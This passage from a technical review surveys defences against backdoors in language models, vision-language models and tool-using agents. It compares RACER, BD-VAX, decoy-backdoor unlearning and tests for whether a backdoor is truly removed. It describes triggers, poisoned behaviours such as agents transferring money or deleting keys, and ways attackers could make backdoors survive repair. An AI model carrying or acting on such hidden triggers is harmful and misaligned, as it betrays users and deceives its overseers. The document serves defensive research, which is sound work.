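Wei and colleagues planted 36 backdoors in three models with about 7 billion weights each. The triggers were in the picture, the text or both, and made the model either add the attacker's text to its answer or refuse to answer. RACER cut the average attack success rate from 98.6% to 1.1%, and to 0% in 32 of the 36 cases. The highest remaining rate was 20.4%, for a faint watermark trigger in LLaVA.

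When RACER was built up from a CROW-style method one component at a time, most of the improvement on the refusal backdoors came from the last component. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over six attacks.

| Version | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.3% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| CROW-style penalty, one step | 94.1% | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| 20 steps | 93.3% | 72.1% | 96.7% |
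| 20 steps, deep layers, separate averages | 83.5% | 48.7% | 81.3% |
| The same with extra weight on text (RACER) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Where the turning happens doesn't fully explain this, because three of the six attacks had triggers only in the picture. Before the text got extra weight, the average ASR on LLaVA was 83.5%, so even if the other three attacks had an ASR of 100%, the picture triggers still worked at least 67% of the time on average. The extra weight on text therefore also removed backdoors whose triggers weren't in the text. This may be partly because raising w strengthens the whole penalty.

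The bigger worry is how a defender would choose w. With w at 1, the method mostly fails on refusals. With w at 3, LLaVA still added the attacker's text 20.1% of the time, compared with 6.4% at 4. The choice of layers matters just as much, since applying the penalty to every layer left average ASRs of 44.2%, 12.6% and 51.1% on the three models. In RACER's favour, each model used the same settings for all 12 of its backdoors. But a defender who can't measure ASR has no obvious way to pick those settings for each new model. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is manual and suggest automating it using the model's behaviour on clean inputs.

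An attacker could also train the backdoor to avoid abrupt turns. Wei and colleagues argue that this would make the backdoor harder to plant, but they do not test this claim.

### Learning from deliberately poisoned copies

BD-VAX makes a different guess, that all backdoors in a given model end up in roughly the same places. If so, a defender can plant some of their own and see which weights change. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, arrived at it by taking a poisoned Llama 2 model apart. (This is Jung-Eun Kim, not the Kim of NEEDLE.)

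Restoring the original attention weights in the poisoned model left the backdoor working, but restoring the original MLP weights removed it. This required restoring the MLPs in at least 12 consecutive layers, or in four to six if the attention weights in those layers were restored too. The backdoor even survived when the changes poisoning had made to the weights were shuffled between layers. It seems to exist in many copies, any one of which is enough for it to work. That fits reasonably well with *SafeSeek*, which switched off very few neurons but could choose them from anywhere in the model.

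To find the places, the defender makes six pairs of models from the suspect one. Both models in a pair get the same clean fine-tuning data, but one also learns an invented backdoor, such as answering "You are garbage!" to any prompt containing "PurpleWolf". The defender then subtracts:

Δᵢ = weights of poisoned copy i − weights of clean copy i

Any backdoor that was already in the suspect model is in both copies, so it largely cancels out, as do the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. What remains is the change that planting a backdoor requires. Each neuron j then gets a score:

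score(j) = average of ‖Δᵢ,ⱼ‖ + λ × average over pairs of max(0, s(Δᵢ,ⱼ, Δₖ,ⱼ))

The first term is high if planting backdoors changes the neuron a lot, and the second is high if different backdoors change it in the same direction. λ is 0.01. In the main tests with access to all the weights, Li and Kim assigned new random values to the top-scoring 3% of MLP neurons in a model with 7 billion weights, or 8% in one with 13 billion. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200 clean examples to restore its fluency.

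The evidence for a shared signature is mixed. In a test on a refusal backdoor, using six pairs instead of one lowered the attack success rate from 40.91% to 10.66%, so comparing several backdoors helps. But scoring neurons only by how much they changed worked about as well, at 10.26%, while scoring them only by whether they changed in a consistent direction left the rate at 77.04%. The consistency term therefore did not improve removal, although the model's average test score was about half a point higher with it.

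*Plato's Form* (2026) describes a method closely related to BD-VAX. The method builds a prototype of a backdoor from pairs of clean and backdoored models, then weakens the parts of the suspect model that align with the prototype.

### The methods on a common benchmark

BackdoorLLM is a public benchmark from 2024 with ready-made attacks and poisoned data for language models. Li and Kim used attacks like those in the benchmark to compare BD-VAX with five other methods. The planted behaviour was either an insult or a refusal. The trigger was the word "BadMagic" in one attack, the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" in another, and "Current year: 2024" in a third. A fourth attack chose among those three triggers at random, and a fifth used a composite trigger.

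The table gives the average ASR over the five attacks when the defender could change all the weights. The averages were recalculated from the published figures for each attack, because a few of the printed averages don't match those figures.

| Model and behaviour | No repair | Fine-tuning | Pruning | 4-bit quantization | Fine-pruning | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, insult | 28.2% | 29.2% | 13.4% | 16.4% | 10.1% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
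| Llama 2 13B, insult | 52.4% | 52.2% | 44.1% | 42.9% | 17.9% | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusal | 82.0% | 82.7% | 65.8% | 43.6% | 45.6% | 51.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, refusal | 87.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% | 68.1% | 61.8% | 68.4% | 26.5% |

BD-VAX ranks first in every row of a comparison run by its own developers. CROW places second in one row, quantization in another, and fine-pruning in two. Plain fine-tuning has no effect on the backdoors.

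The smaller model's average for insult attacks effectively measures removal of only two backdoors, because two of the five attacks worked less than 5% of the time before any repair and a third worked 14% of the time. The averages also hide large differences between the models. On the "BadMagic" refusal backdoor, CROW lowered ASR from 98.9% to 21.9% in the smaller model but only from 100% to 99% in the larger one. Fine-pruning worked better on the larger model against the "BadMagic" insult backdoor, leaving ASR at 2.7%, compared with 18.6% in the smaller model.

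Kim and colleagues later reran the comparison for NEEDLE and got different results, with CROW doing far better than BD-VAX on Gemma and far worse on Qwen. They also found a flaw in BackdoorLLM's refusal data, which teaches models to give the planted refusal often even without the trigger, especially to harmful requests. This makes it hard to tell the backdoor from the model's ordinary safety training. They added clean examples to correct this, so the two comparisons aren't quite the same test.

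### Why the rankings change

How well fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends heavily on the base model, even when everything else stays the same. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned each of their three models on the same 100 clean examples. One backdoor made the model add the attacker's text whenever a small patch appeared in the picture. Its ASR fell from 90.8% to 9.2% on LLaVA and from 97.6% to 1.6% on Qwen2-VL, but on Qwen2.5-VL it rose slightly, from 97.2% to 97.6%. Anyone who had tested plain fine-tuning only on Qwen2-VL would have thought it solved the problem.

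How well these defenses work also depends on where the trigger appears. Across all three models, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a CROW-style penalty left average ASRs between 53.7% and 72.7% for triggers in pictures, and between 94.8% and 99.8% for triggers in text or in both. A benchmark with mostly picture triggers would therefore make all three defenses look much better than one with mostly text triggers.

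Whether clean training removes a backdoor also depends on how the attacker trained it. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, stronger backdoors survived clean training better than weaker ones. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned small image classifiers with the same settings, which cleared the backdoor from all 11 models they had trained with one toolkit's recipe but from only one of the eight they had trained with their own. Both groups had the same type of trigger, but the networks and the share of poisoned data differed.

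Researchers also don't always choose a method's settings in the same way. Li and Kim complain that some published improvements depend on unrealistically high learning rates, so they tested every method at ordinary ones. A method that needs a high rate to work will therefore do worse in their table than in the paper that introduced it.

A defender doesn't know what kind of trigger they face or how strong the backdoor is, so a removal method's average result across a benchmark's attacks isn't much of a guide to how well it will work on their model.

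### What the cost figures measure

Papers on removal usually report the cost of a repair as the drop in the backdoored model's clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues point out that this mixes up two things: what it costs to remove a backdoor, and what the method does to any model. To separate them, they train a twin with the same recipe but essentially no poison, at most ten images, and put it through the same repair. The twin's loss is

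accuracy of the twin before repair − accuracy of the twin after repair

They did this with BackdoorBench, a widely used toolkit for image classifiers. Fine-tuning appeared to take 2.10 points from models with a BadNets backdoor, but the twins lost only 0.13. With I-BAU, another repair method, the twins lost 5.70 points, more than the backdoored models did.

They also found a mistake in the toolkit's settings. Training normally ends with a lower learning rate, which lets the model settle. For three of the toolkit's sixteen attacks, the rate is set to drop only after 100 passes over the data, but training stops at 100, so it never drops. The resulting models are undertrained, so almost any further training improves them, and a repair seems to raise accuracy. For one of these attacks, three methods based on fine-tuning raised the twins' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After Xu and colleagues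 corrected the schedule, the same methods lowered it by 0.78 points. Of the 48 papers on defences that they read in full, two relied on such cases to claim that removing a backdoor does not reduce accuracy.

Something similar happens with language models. The smaller Llama model scored 6.27 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, before Li and Kim planted the "BadMagic" insult in it, and 3.52 afterward. BD-VAX brought the score back to 5.68. The recovery didn't come from removing the backdoor, since plain fine-tuning brought the score back to 5.76 while leaving ASR at 60%.

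If a company repairs every downloaded model as a precaution, most of the models it repairs will be clean, so the repair's effect on clean models matters most. Wei and colleagues measured this effect, and the table gives accuracy on questions about pictures before and after RACER.

| Model | Backdoored, before and after | Clean, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 70.9%, 70.7% | 72.9%, 70.4% |
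| Qwen2-VL | 79.5%, 77.7% | 79.4%, 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 79.0%, 78.9% | 78.4%, 75.8% |

The backdoored models lost between 0.1 and 1.8 points, but the three clean models lost about 2.5 each. Each clean score comes from only 300 questions, so a drop of this size in one model could be chance, though all three fell by nearly the same amount. A loss of two or three points is modest, but it is larger than the results on backdoored models suggest.

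The amount of clean data also affects how much performance a model loses when a defender tries to remove a backdoor. In Xu and colleagues' tests, fine-pruning lowered the performance of a model with no backdoor by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data, and by 0.28 points when they had all of it. Defenders of foundation models nearly always have far less than 1%.

### Training on unrelated data

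If any further training tends to weaken a backdoor, a defender could skip the sophisticated methods and train the model on something unrelated until the backdoor is gone. Some AI safety researchers tested this in 2026. They build models with planted bad behaviour to try out alignment techniques, and had noticed that training such models to talk like a pirate often made the bad behaviour disappear.

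They set the test up as a contest between two teams. One team planted 15 backdoors, one at a time, in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. These included the DEPLOYMENT backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* and one that made the model mention cats. The other team fine-tuned each resulting model on ordinary questions, answered by a different model instructed to talk like a pirate. None of this data contained a trigger. During training, the researchers tracked how often the backdoor still worked and how the model's score on a maths test compared with its score before the pirate training.

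On the sturdier backdoors, the bad behaviour had fallen by only about 25% on average by the time the maths score dropped by 10%. A backdoor that had worked every time would still work about three times in four. The defender could keep going, but each further reduction would also remove more of the model's ability, and they wouldn't know when to stop because they can see only the maths score.

The researchers tested whether the pirate training simply erases whatever the model learned last. They had a model memorise the answers to a knowledge test and then trained it to talk like a pirate, and it forgot very little. Recent learning can therefore survive this sort of training, though a memorised answer is simpler than most behaviours.

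Backdoors planted by training all the weights were much harder to remove than those planted with a low-rank adapter, and the higher the adapter's rank, the closer the difficulty came to that of full training. Model size was a less reliable predictor of difficulty. A backdoor in an 8-billion-weight Llama model outlasted the same one in a 70-billion-weight model, contrary to what *Sleeper Agents* would suggest, and tests on another family of models showed no consistent pattern.

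The researchers recommend that anyone proposing a new removal technique first check whether unrelated training removes the backdoor just as well. Wei and colleagues planted their backdoors with low-rank adapters while also training the small component that connects the picture encoder to the language model, so those backdoors could be of the fragile kind. Wei and colleagues, like Li and Kim, compared their method with plain fine-tuning, which mostly failed. But that fine-tuning used only 100 or 200 clean examples, so it isn't known whether more unrelated training would have matched RACER or BD-VAX, or what drawbacks it would have had.

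## Removing an unknown backdoor by training away a known one

Training a model to talk like a pirate weakens some backdoors by accident. A defender can try to weaken backdoors deliberately by planting a second one in the suspect model, with a trigger they choose, and then training the model to ignore that trigger. In many tests, this weakened or removed both the planted backdoor and others that the training had not targeted.

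BD-VAX also has the defender plant backdoors, but in copies of the model, to find out which neurons to reset. Here the planted backdoor goes into the model under repair, and ordinary fine-tuning does the rest. If t is the defender's trigger, y* the planted response and y the proper answer to prompt x, the two steps are

planting: minimise −Σ log P(y* | x ⊕ t)

unlearning: minimise −Σ log P(y | x ⊕ t)

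Both steps usually include clean examples to protect ordinary behaviour. The defender can measure the planted backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) before and after unlearning, but not the unknown backdoor's.

### Early versions of the method

In *Backdoor Collapse* (October 2025), Lin and colleagues planted two backdoors in models that already had one. In their main example, the attacker's trigger made the model begin its answer with "Aha", and the planted triggers made it reply "What can I say". The attacker's trigger then produced final-layer activations close to those of the planted triggers, and the model tended to give the planted reply instead of the attacker's. They then trained the model to answer correctly when a prompt contained the planted triggers. Across three models that judged film reviews, this reduced the average attack success rate from about 97% to 4.4%, while fine-tuning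 on clean data reduced it to about 74%.

*P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the planted backdoor instead of training it away. The model learns to give the correct answers under new labels when a harmless trigger is present, and the software around the model adds that trigger to every input. On a Llama model that classified film reviews, this cut the success rate of six attacks from nearly 100% to between 4% and 11%. But the attacker's backdoor may still be in the weights, so the method does little to protect a developer who downloads the model without that software.

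Kim and Lee (2026) consider a developer who is about to train on data that may be poisoned (*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*). The developer adds a few triggers, each paired with a string of random words, and trains on all the data together. They then use 128 clean examples to teach the model to ignore the added triggers. With four triggers, the attack success rate was at most 3.7% in all 16 tests on a Llama and a Qwen model with 7 and 8 billion weights. The protection lowered the share of clean instructions that the Qwen model followed to between 77% and 89%, compared with 90% for a model trained on clean data alone.

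The number of planted triggers mattered a great deal. The table shows ASR on a smaller Qwen model (1.7 billion weights) that the attacker had trained to be rude.

| Triggers planted | Rare word | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | Paraphrasing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

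Kim and Lee suggest that with six triggers, the model learns that anything odd in a prompt needs a special response. A defender who didn't know the attacker's trigger would see no difference between the last two rows. With four triggers, though, accuracy under the attacker's trigger was 69% to 79%, compared with 76% to 79% on clean prompts, so the model was mostly answering properly again.

### Which backdoors disappear together

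In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (June 2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested how far the removal of one backdoor affects others. They used eight backdoors in four classes:

- switching to French or to German
- describing something positive or something negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case

Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. The researchers planted all eight backdoors in two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion weights by continuing pretraining for 50 steps. They also used two of the Gaperon models, which came with French and German backdoors, and planted the other six in them.

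They then removed one backdoor at a time, each from a fresh copy of the model. Each removal took 20 steps on ordinary web text, with the trigger inserted into 1% of the samples (only about 200) and the original text continuing after it. A control run of the same length on text without triggers left the backdoors working, so any wider effect of a removal came from learning to ignore the trigger.

On the 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The effect usually worked in both directions. But removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly untouched. A higher learning rate or more triggered samples made a removal spread further.

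Backdoors that output a fixed sentence were the exception on every model. Removing them weakened some other backdoors, but they still worked almost every time after other backdoors were removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors rely on a broader or sturdier mechanism. Removing one would then disturb parts of the model that other backdoors use, but removing a different backdoor wouldn't disturb enough of that mechanism to disable it. They didn't test this explanation. The result is a concern because many harmful backdoors, such as one that inserts a particular command into code, also produce a fixed output.

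The removals did little harm. On the 8-billion-weight Qwen model, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were between 69.5% and 69.8% after removal, against 69.9% for the control. The larger drop came during the planting stage, when the model's score fell from 74.7% to 70.0%. Bouger and colleagues attribute this drop to continued pretraining on web text rather than to the backdoors, but a defender who followed their procedure would still have to accept it.

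### Measuring how alike two removals are

To explain why some removals spread, Bouger and colleagues define the Cross Activation Shift Distance. Take the French backdoor as the target. For each attention head and MLP, they compare the activations before and after a removal r, on prompts that contain the French trigger:

shift_ℓ(r) = average over prompts of (1 − s(a_ℓ before r, a_ℓ after r))

Here a_ℓ is the activation of component ℓ at the last token, and s is cosine similarity. The distance between removal r and the removal that targets French directly is

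distance = Σ |shift_ℓ(r) − shift_ℓ(French)|

where the sum runs over all the components. Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.40. If removing the German one shifts them by 0.25, 0.05 and 0.35, the distance is 0.10. If removing "BOB" shifts them by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03, it is 0.66. (These numbers are invented.)

In the experiments, shorter distances went with lower ASR. The average rank correlation between the two was between 0.875 and 0.945 on the Qwen and Llama models and 0.72 on the larger Gaperon model, where 1 means the two always rise and fall together. The relationship looked like a threshold, since an untargeted backdoor kept working during a removal until the distance had fallen far enough, and then failed quickly.

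This describes what happens well but only partly explains why. A removal that stops the French trigger from working almost has to change how the model processes that trigger, so we should expect some correlation. The measure also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals could push a component in different directions by the same amount and still count as identical. And it can't guide a real repair, because computing it requires the unknown trigger.

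### Planting a second backdoor in an agent

Huang and colleagues (August 2026) studied the two steps separately in agents that use software tools. The agents all ran on Qwen3-8B in simulated offices, banks and households. The triggers were a city in the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request, and a formal style. The harmful actions included transferring money, changing a password and deleting a directory of security keys.

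In each experiment, the researchers installed an original backdoor and then planted a second one with a different trigger and a different harmful action. They ran 115 experiments, but the planted backdoor didn't take hold in 15 of them. The 56% erasure rate given earlier is for the other 100.

The agents also learned to announce a trigger with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting on it. This let the researchers measure whether an agent recognised a trigger separately from whether it carried out the action.

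| Outcome for the original backdoor after planting | How it behaves when triggered | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Original action under 5% of the time, trigger mostly unannounced | 56 |
| Rerouted | Original action at most 5% of the time, trigger still announced at least half the time | 19 |
| Weakened | Somewhere in between | 10 |
| Persisted | Original action at least half the time | 15 |

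"Rerouted" means that the old trigger may now set off the new action. An agent that used to delete keys when the user was in Reykjavik might now transfer money instead. This clearly happened in only eight of the 19 rerouted experiments, where the old trigger produced the new action at least half the time. In the others, the agent often announced the trigger without reliably taking either action. The erased group also included a few agents that took the new action without announcing the trigger.

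Rerouting was strongest when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities. The agent uses the same announcement for both, and planting the known trigger probably changes what follows that announcement. No original backdoor persisted with same-type triggers, which would help a defender who could guess the original trigger's type.

It isn't clear how much of the erasure came from planting a backdoor rather than from fine-tuning in general. Huang and colleagues didn't compare their method with fine-tuning the backdoored agents on clean tasks alone, and clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor from Zhan and colleagues' coding agents.

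The way the attacker writes the poisoned examples also affects whether a backdoor survives planting. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived with an ASR of 54% to 77% and rebuilt them using examples from a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, with an ASR of 100%, but planting erased four of the five. Five cases are a small sample, but they suggest that backdoors that start out equally effective can differ greatly in how well they survive planting.

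### Unlearning the planted backdoor

Planting a backdoor leaves the agent with a new harmful behaviour and, in many cases, some of the old one, so the defender next trains it to unlearn the planted backdoor. Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of training data for this. In one, the agent sees the planted trigger and just does the user's task. In the other, it points out the trigger, declines the harmful action and then does the task.

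They report that unlearning removed nearly all the original backdoors that had survived the planting of the known one. In the runs they list individually, the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 cases with the first kind of data and 14 of 18 with the second. Few of the original backdoors in those runs had fully persisted, so these fractions probably overstate how well the method works. The difference between the two kinds of data could be due to chance. Using the first kind lowered the agents' success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

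The planted backdoor stopped working in 37 of 40 runs, and its ASR was 1% to 2% in the other three. After training on the second kind of data, agents still announced the planted trigger every time but no longer carried out the action. Training can therefore stop an agent from acting on a trigger that it still recognises.

The model may also still partly recognise the original trigger. Huang and colleagues examined one agent with the J-lens, which estimates which words the activations at each layer are pushing the model towards. The original backdoor had made this agent transfer money for users whose internet addresses fell in a certain range. After a different backdoor was planted and unlearned, the agent behaved normally for those users, but words connected with the old trigger still ranked among the top ten in some layers, so normal behaviour is weaker evidence of removal than it seems.

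### When the attacker has planted several

An attacker can install several backdoors in case one is removed. When Huang and colleagues trained two, three or four into the same agent, planting another erased only 28 of 78 backdoors, or about 36%. Most of the additional surviving backdoors were rerouted or weakened.

In agents where at least one original backdoor had survived planting, unlearning the planted backdoor still brought 19 of 21 originals below 5%. In another test, the defender already knew one of the original triggers and trained the agent to ignore it. This cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same agents, or 87%.

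Removing the backdoor triggered by internet addresses helped least with the others, and a backdoor triggered by French requests still made one agent transfer money every time. The result therefore depends on which backdoor the defender trains away, and the defender can't know beforehand which one will remove the rest.

### When the two backdoors have different goals

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (June 2026), Iwahana and colleagues tested the method on backdoors that switch off refusals. The attacker's trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a sentence structure. The defender planted a backdoor with the same effect, triggered by the word "BadMagic". On three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, unlearning the "BadMagic" backdoor cut the unknown backdoor's ASR from 55–93% to at most 7%. The method also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights. On the Llama model,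 fine-tuning on refusals without any trigger left an ASR of 24–88%.

To see why removal carried over from one backdoor to another, they measured the average change in activations that each trigger causes, much as NEEDLE does. In the middle and later layers, these changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Similar answers might explain some of this similarity, but in a comparison of 16 prompts, a jailbreak that produced nearly the same answers without a backdoor changed the activations less similarly.

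The backdoors were also less specific than the attacker intended. In the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" got past refusals on 33% of harmful requests before anyone had planted it as a trigger, compared with 5% with no trigger. Training the model to ignore one odd string may also make it ignore another partly because it already responded to them similarly.

The method barely worked when the known and unknown backdoors had different goals. Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model insult the user and then trained it away, but the unknown backdoor, which switched off refusals, remained mostly effective. They therefore assume that the defender knows the attacker's goal but not the trigger.

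This seems to conflict with Kim and Lee's results, where unlearning strings of random words removed rudeness and unwanted refusals, possibly because their planted and unknown backdoors both affected responses to ordinary requests. A backdoor that switches off refusals affects only responses to harmful requests, and learning not to insult people doesn't train a model to refuse those requests. Whether the two backdoors share a goal may therefore matter less than whether the unlearning data cover the kind of request the attacker cares about. No experiment has yet tested these two factors separately.

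Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a defender who doesn't know the unknown backdoor's goal could plant several backdoors with different goals and remove them together. Kim and Lee's failure with six triggers is a reason for caution, though their experiment used a small model and meaningless responses.

An attacker who expects this defence would choose a backdoor unlike those a defender is likely to plant. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that unlearning can be complete only if it is aligned with the backdoor. Experiments on image classifiers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) support this. Training on substitute triggers with correct labels left attack success rates above 95% for three kinds of backdoor on CIFAR10. Iwahana and colleagues point out that the attacker can't see which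 backdoor the defender will plant, but they didn't test an attacker who tries to avoid the likely choices.

### Backdoors from someone else

In most of these experiments, the same team built both the unknown backdoor and the known one, often with the same tools and similar data. This could make the two more alike than a real attacker's backdoor and a defender's would be.

Two models that Lin and colleagues tested are partial exceptions. Another team had backdoored them by rewarding harmful answers when a trigger was present. Lin and colleagues report an ASR of at most 8.25% after repair across their tests of different ways to insert a backdoor.

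The other exception is Gaperon, where Bouger and colleagues planted the lower-case backdoor in the 8-billion-weight model and found that removing it weakened both language backdoors left from pretraining. Of these tests, this one comes closest to repairing a poisoned base model, although one researcher worked on both Gaperon and the removal study. But the team planted six backdoors before finding that removing this one helped. A defender who couldn't test the French and German triggers wouldn't have known which of the six to remove.

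## What tests can show about whether a backdoor is gone

A defender who knows the trigger can add it to test prompts after a repair and count how often the model misbehaves. A count of zero doesn't prove that the repair succeeded, because the backdoor may still activate occasionally or may now produce output that the test doesn't count as misbehavior. The model may also have another trigger that nobody has tried. Even if the backdoor has stopped responding to its trigger, it can come back after a little more training.

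### Zero successes in 100 tests

If a repaired model's true attack success rate (ASR) is p, and the test prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no successful attacks in 100 triggered prompts is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, a clean result rules out any rate for which that chance is below 5%. The limit is the p that solves

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is about 3%. For n prompts the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that ASR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a success. A backdoor that works 1% of the time would pass the 100-prompt test 37% of the time. If a coding agent met the trigger in 1,000 projects, as in the earlier example, a 3% rate would mean about 30 attempts to upload someone's passwords.

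It is hard to make test prompts independent of one another. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) saw no successful attacks on a repaired model in 1,000 triggered prompts, and they give a 95% interval of 0 to 0.38% for the attack success rate. But they made the 1,000 prompts by adding 20 endings to each of 50 instructions. If the outcome depends mainly on the instruction, the test is closer to 50 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 6%. Fu and Gao allowed for this when they compared the model before and after repair. The backdoor affected at least 36 of the 50 instructions before repair and none after, which is still a clear improvement.

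These limits don't apply to triggers that nobody tried. As Khilar points out, finding a trigger by testing would mean guessing it. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, the defender planted a backdoor that made a search agent's retriever return one chosen document, then trained the retriever to unlearn it. On 512 pairs from the training data, the planted backdoor's success rate rose to 100% and then fell to 0%, but the zero was misleading because the attacker's original backdoor still worked.

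A defender who tries many possible triggers must also decide what counts as misbehaviour. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's goal. Models have many harmless behaviours that look like backdoors, such as reliably changing their output in response to "Respond Spanish:". The claim is a little too strong, since Haselhorst and colleagues found suspicious subjects without knowing the goal by comparing a model with a clean one, though a person still had to work out what those subjects meant.

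Knowing the backdoor's goal isn't enough to show that it's gone, either. Hughes and colleagues tried a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens on models with planted backdoors. The planted trigger usually worked well, but many other tokens also got past the models' refusals, and in one Qwen model the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. A tester who tries only the planted phrase on a repaired model could miss all the others.

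### Attacks that change form

A tester also has to recognise a successful attack. The forum replication of *Backdoor Attribution*, described earlier, showed that exact matching can fail badly when a repaired model refuses in slightly different words. It instead had a language model classify every answer as good, strange, wrong or refused. On a sample of 280 answers checked by hand, the language model was right 95.4% of the time, about as often as the person checking.

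The replication then measured how much of the model's normal quality the trigger still destroyed:

remaining effect = 1 − (good answers with the trigger ÷ good answers expected without it)

For the repaired Llama model, the remaining effect was 1 − 30.47/65.63, or about 54%, whereas the original study had reported an ASR below 5%. For Qwen, the remaining effect was 72%, against a reported ASR of 25%. Either the backdoor or damage done by the repair can give a user who types the trigger a bad answer. The new measure doesn't distinguish between these causes, so a tester still has to check the model on clean prompts.

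Scores on clean prompts can be misleading too, because planting a backdoor may change them. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with models fine-tuned similarly without poison. Scores hardly differed on three standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the difference ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points.

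*ToxScreen* (2026), which appears to be the full paper behind the post, reports that backdoors aimed at refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, while those that made the model favour a particular sentiment or entity raised it. The average over all four tests largely hid these changes, staying within about 2.5% of the clean model's.

This makes the usual before-and-after comparison unreliable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a clean model would score 50% on TruthfulQA and a backdoor raises that to 60%. A perfect repair would bring the score back to 50%, which would look like a ten-point loss. *ToxScreen* suggests treating odd TruthfulQA scores as a warning of tampering, but a defender would need a clean model with similar fine-tuning to know which scores are odd. The backdoored models were also easier to jailbreak without the trigger, and none of the four tests measures this.

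### Repaired models that relearn quickly

A model can pass all these tests and still contain most of what the backdoor needs to work. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by testing how easily repaired models relearned their backdoors.

Min and colleagues used image classifiers with four kinds of backdoor and repaired them with five published methods. All five reduced the attack success rate to very low levels. They then briefly trained each repaired model further on a small dataset in which a few pictures carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They gave the same training to two controls, a model that had never had a backdoor and one that had received an "exact" repair, in which the defender trains on the real trigger with correct labels.

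All five published methods failed. Even with the two that had seemed best, the models' average attack success rate (ASR) climbed back to about 82% for the method based on pruning and 85% for the one based on fine-tuning. ASR stayed low in both controls, the exact repair and a clean model. On one set of CIFAR10 models, for example, the ASR of the exactly repaired models rose only from 1.34% to 2.22%. The clean model didn't learn the backdoor from the same training, so the models from the five published methods hadn't learned it from scratch.

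Retraining a model requires access to its weights, and an attacker with that access could simply plant a new backdoor. Min and colleagues therefore also looked for small changes to triggered pictures that would revive the backdoor without touching the weights. These changes raised ASR by about 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean models. They would be hard for an outsider to develop, though, because the researchers used both a retrained copy of the repaired model and an exactly repaired one. When they reused the changes on models repaired by a different method, ASR averaged 32%.

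### How far a repair moves the weights

To explain the difference between exact repair and the rest, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each backdoored model with those of its repaired version:

W(t) = (1 − t) × W_backdoored + t × W_repaired

At t = 1 the mixture is the repaired model, and lowering t moves it towards the backdoored one. With the five published methods, ASR was above 20% once the mixture was half backdoored model. With exact repair, ASR was still 2% or less at that point, and the backdoor stayed off until the mixture was more than 80% backdoored model. The published methods seem to stop soon after the backdoor switches off, so a little more training is enough to bring it back.

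Their proposed remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, tries to push the model further. At each training step, the defender moves temporarily from the current weights W part of the way back towards the backdoored weights W₀, works out which change would correct the model there, and applies that change to W. In symbols, training minimises

loss at W + ρ × (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

on clean pictures and on pictures with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. The number ρ sets how far back to step. The table gives averages over three or four kinds of backdoor.

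| Image set | Clean accuracy, before and after repair | ASR before repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining | ASR after exact repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 94.57%, 92.68% | 99.09% | 2.24% | 4.55% | 2.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.83%, 75.56% | 97.30% | 0.21% | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 73.10%, 68.23% | 98.63% | 1.56% | 7.48% | 0.88% |

The method resists relearning almost as well as exact repair on the first two image sets. On Tiny-ImageNet, one backdoor returned to 14.26%, and clean accuracy fell by almost five points. On CIFAR10, Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different backdoors, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the attack. As a practical rule, they suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level.

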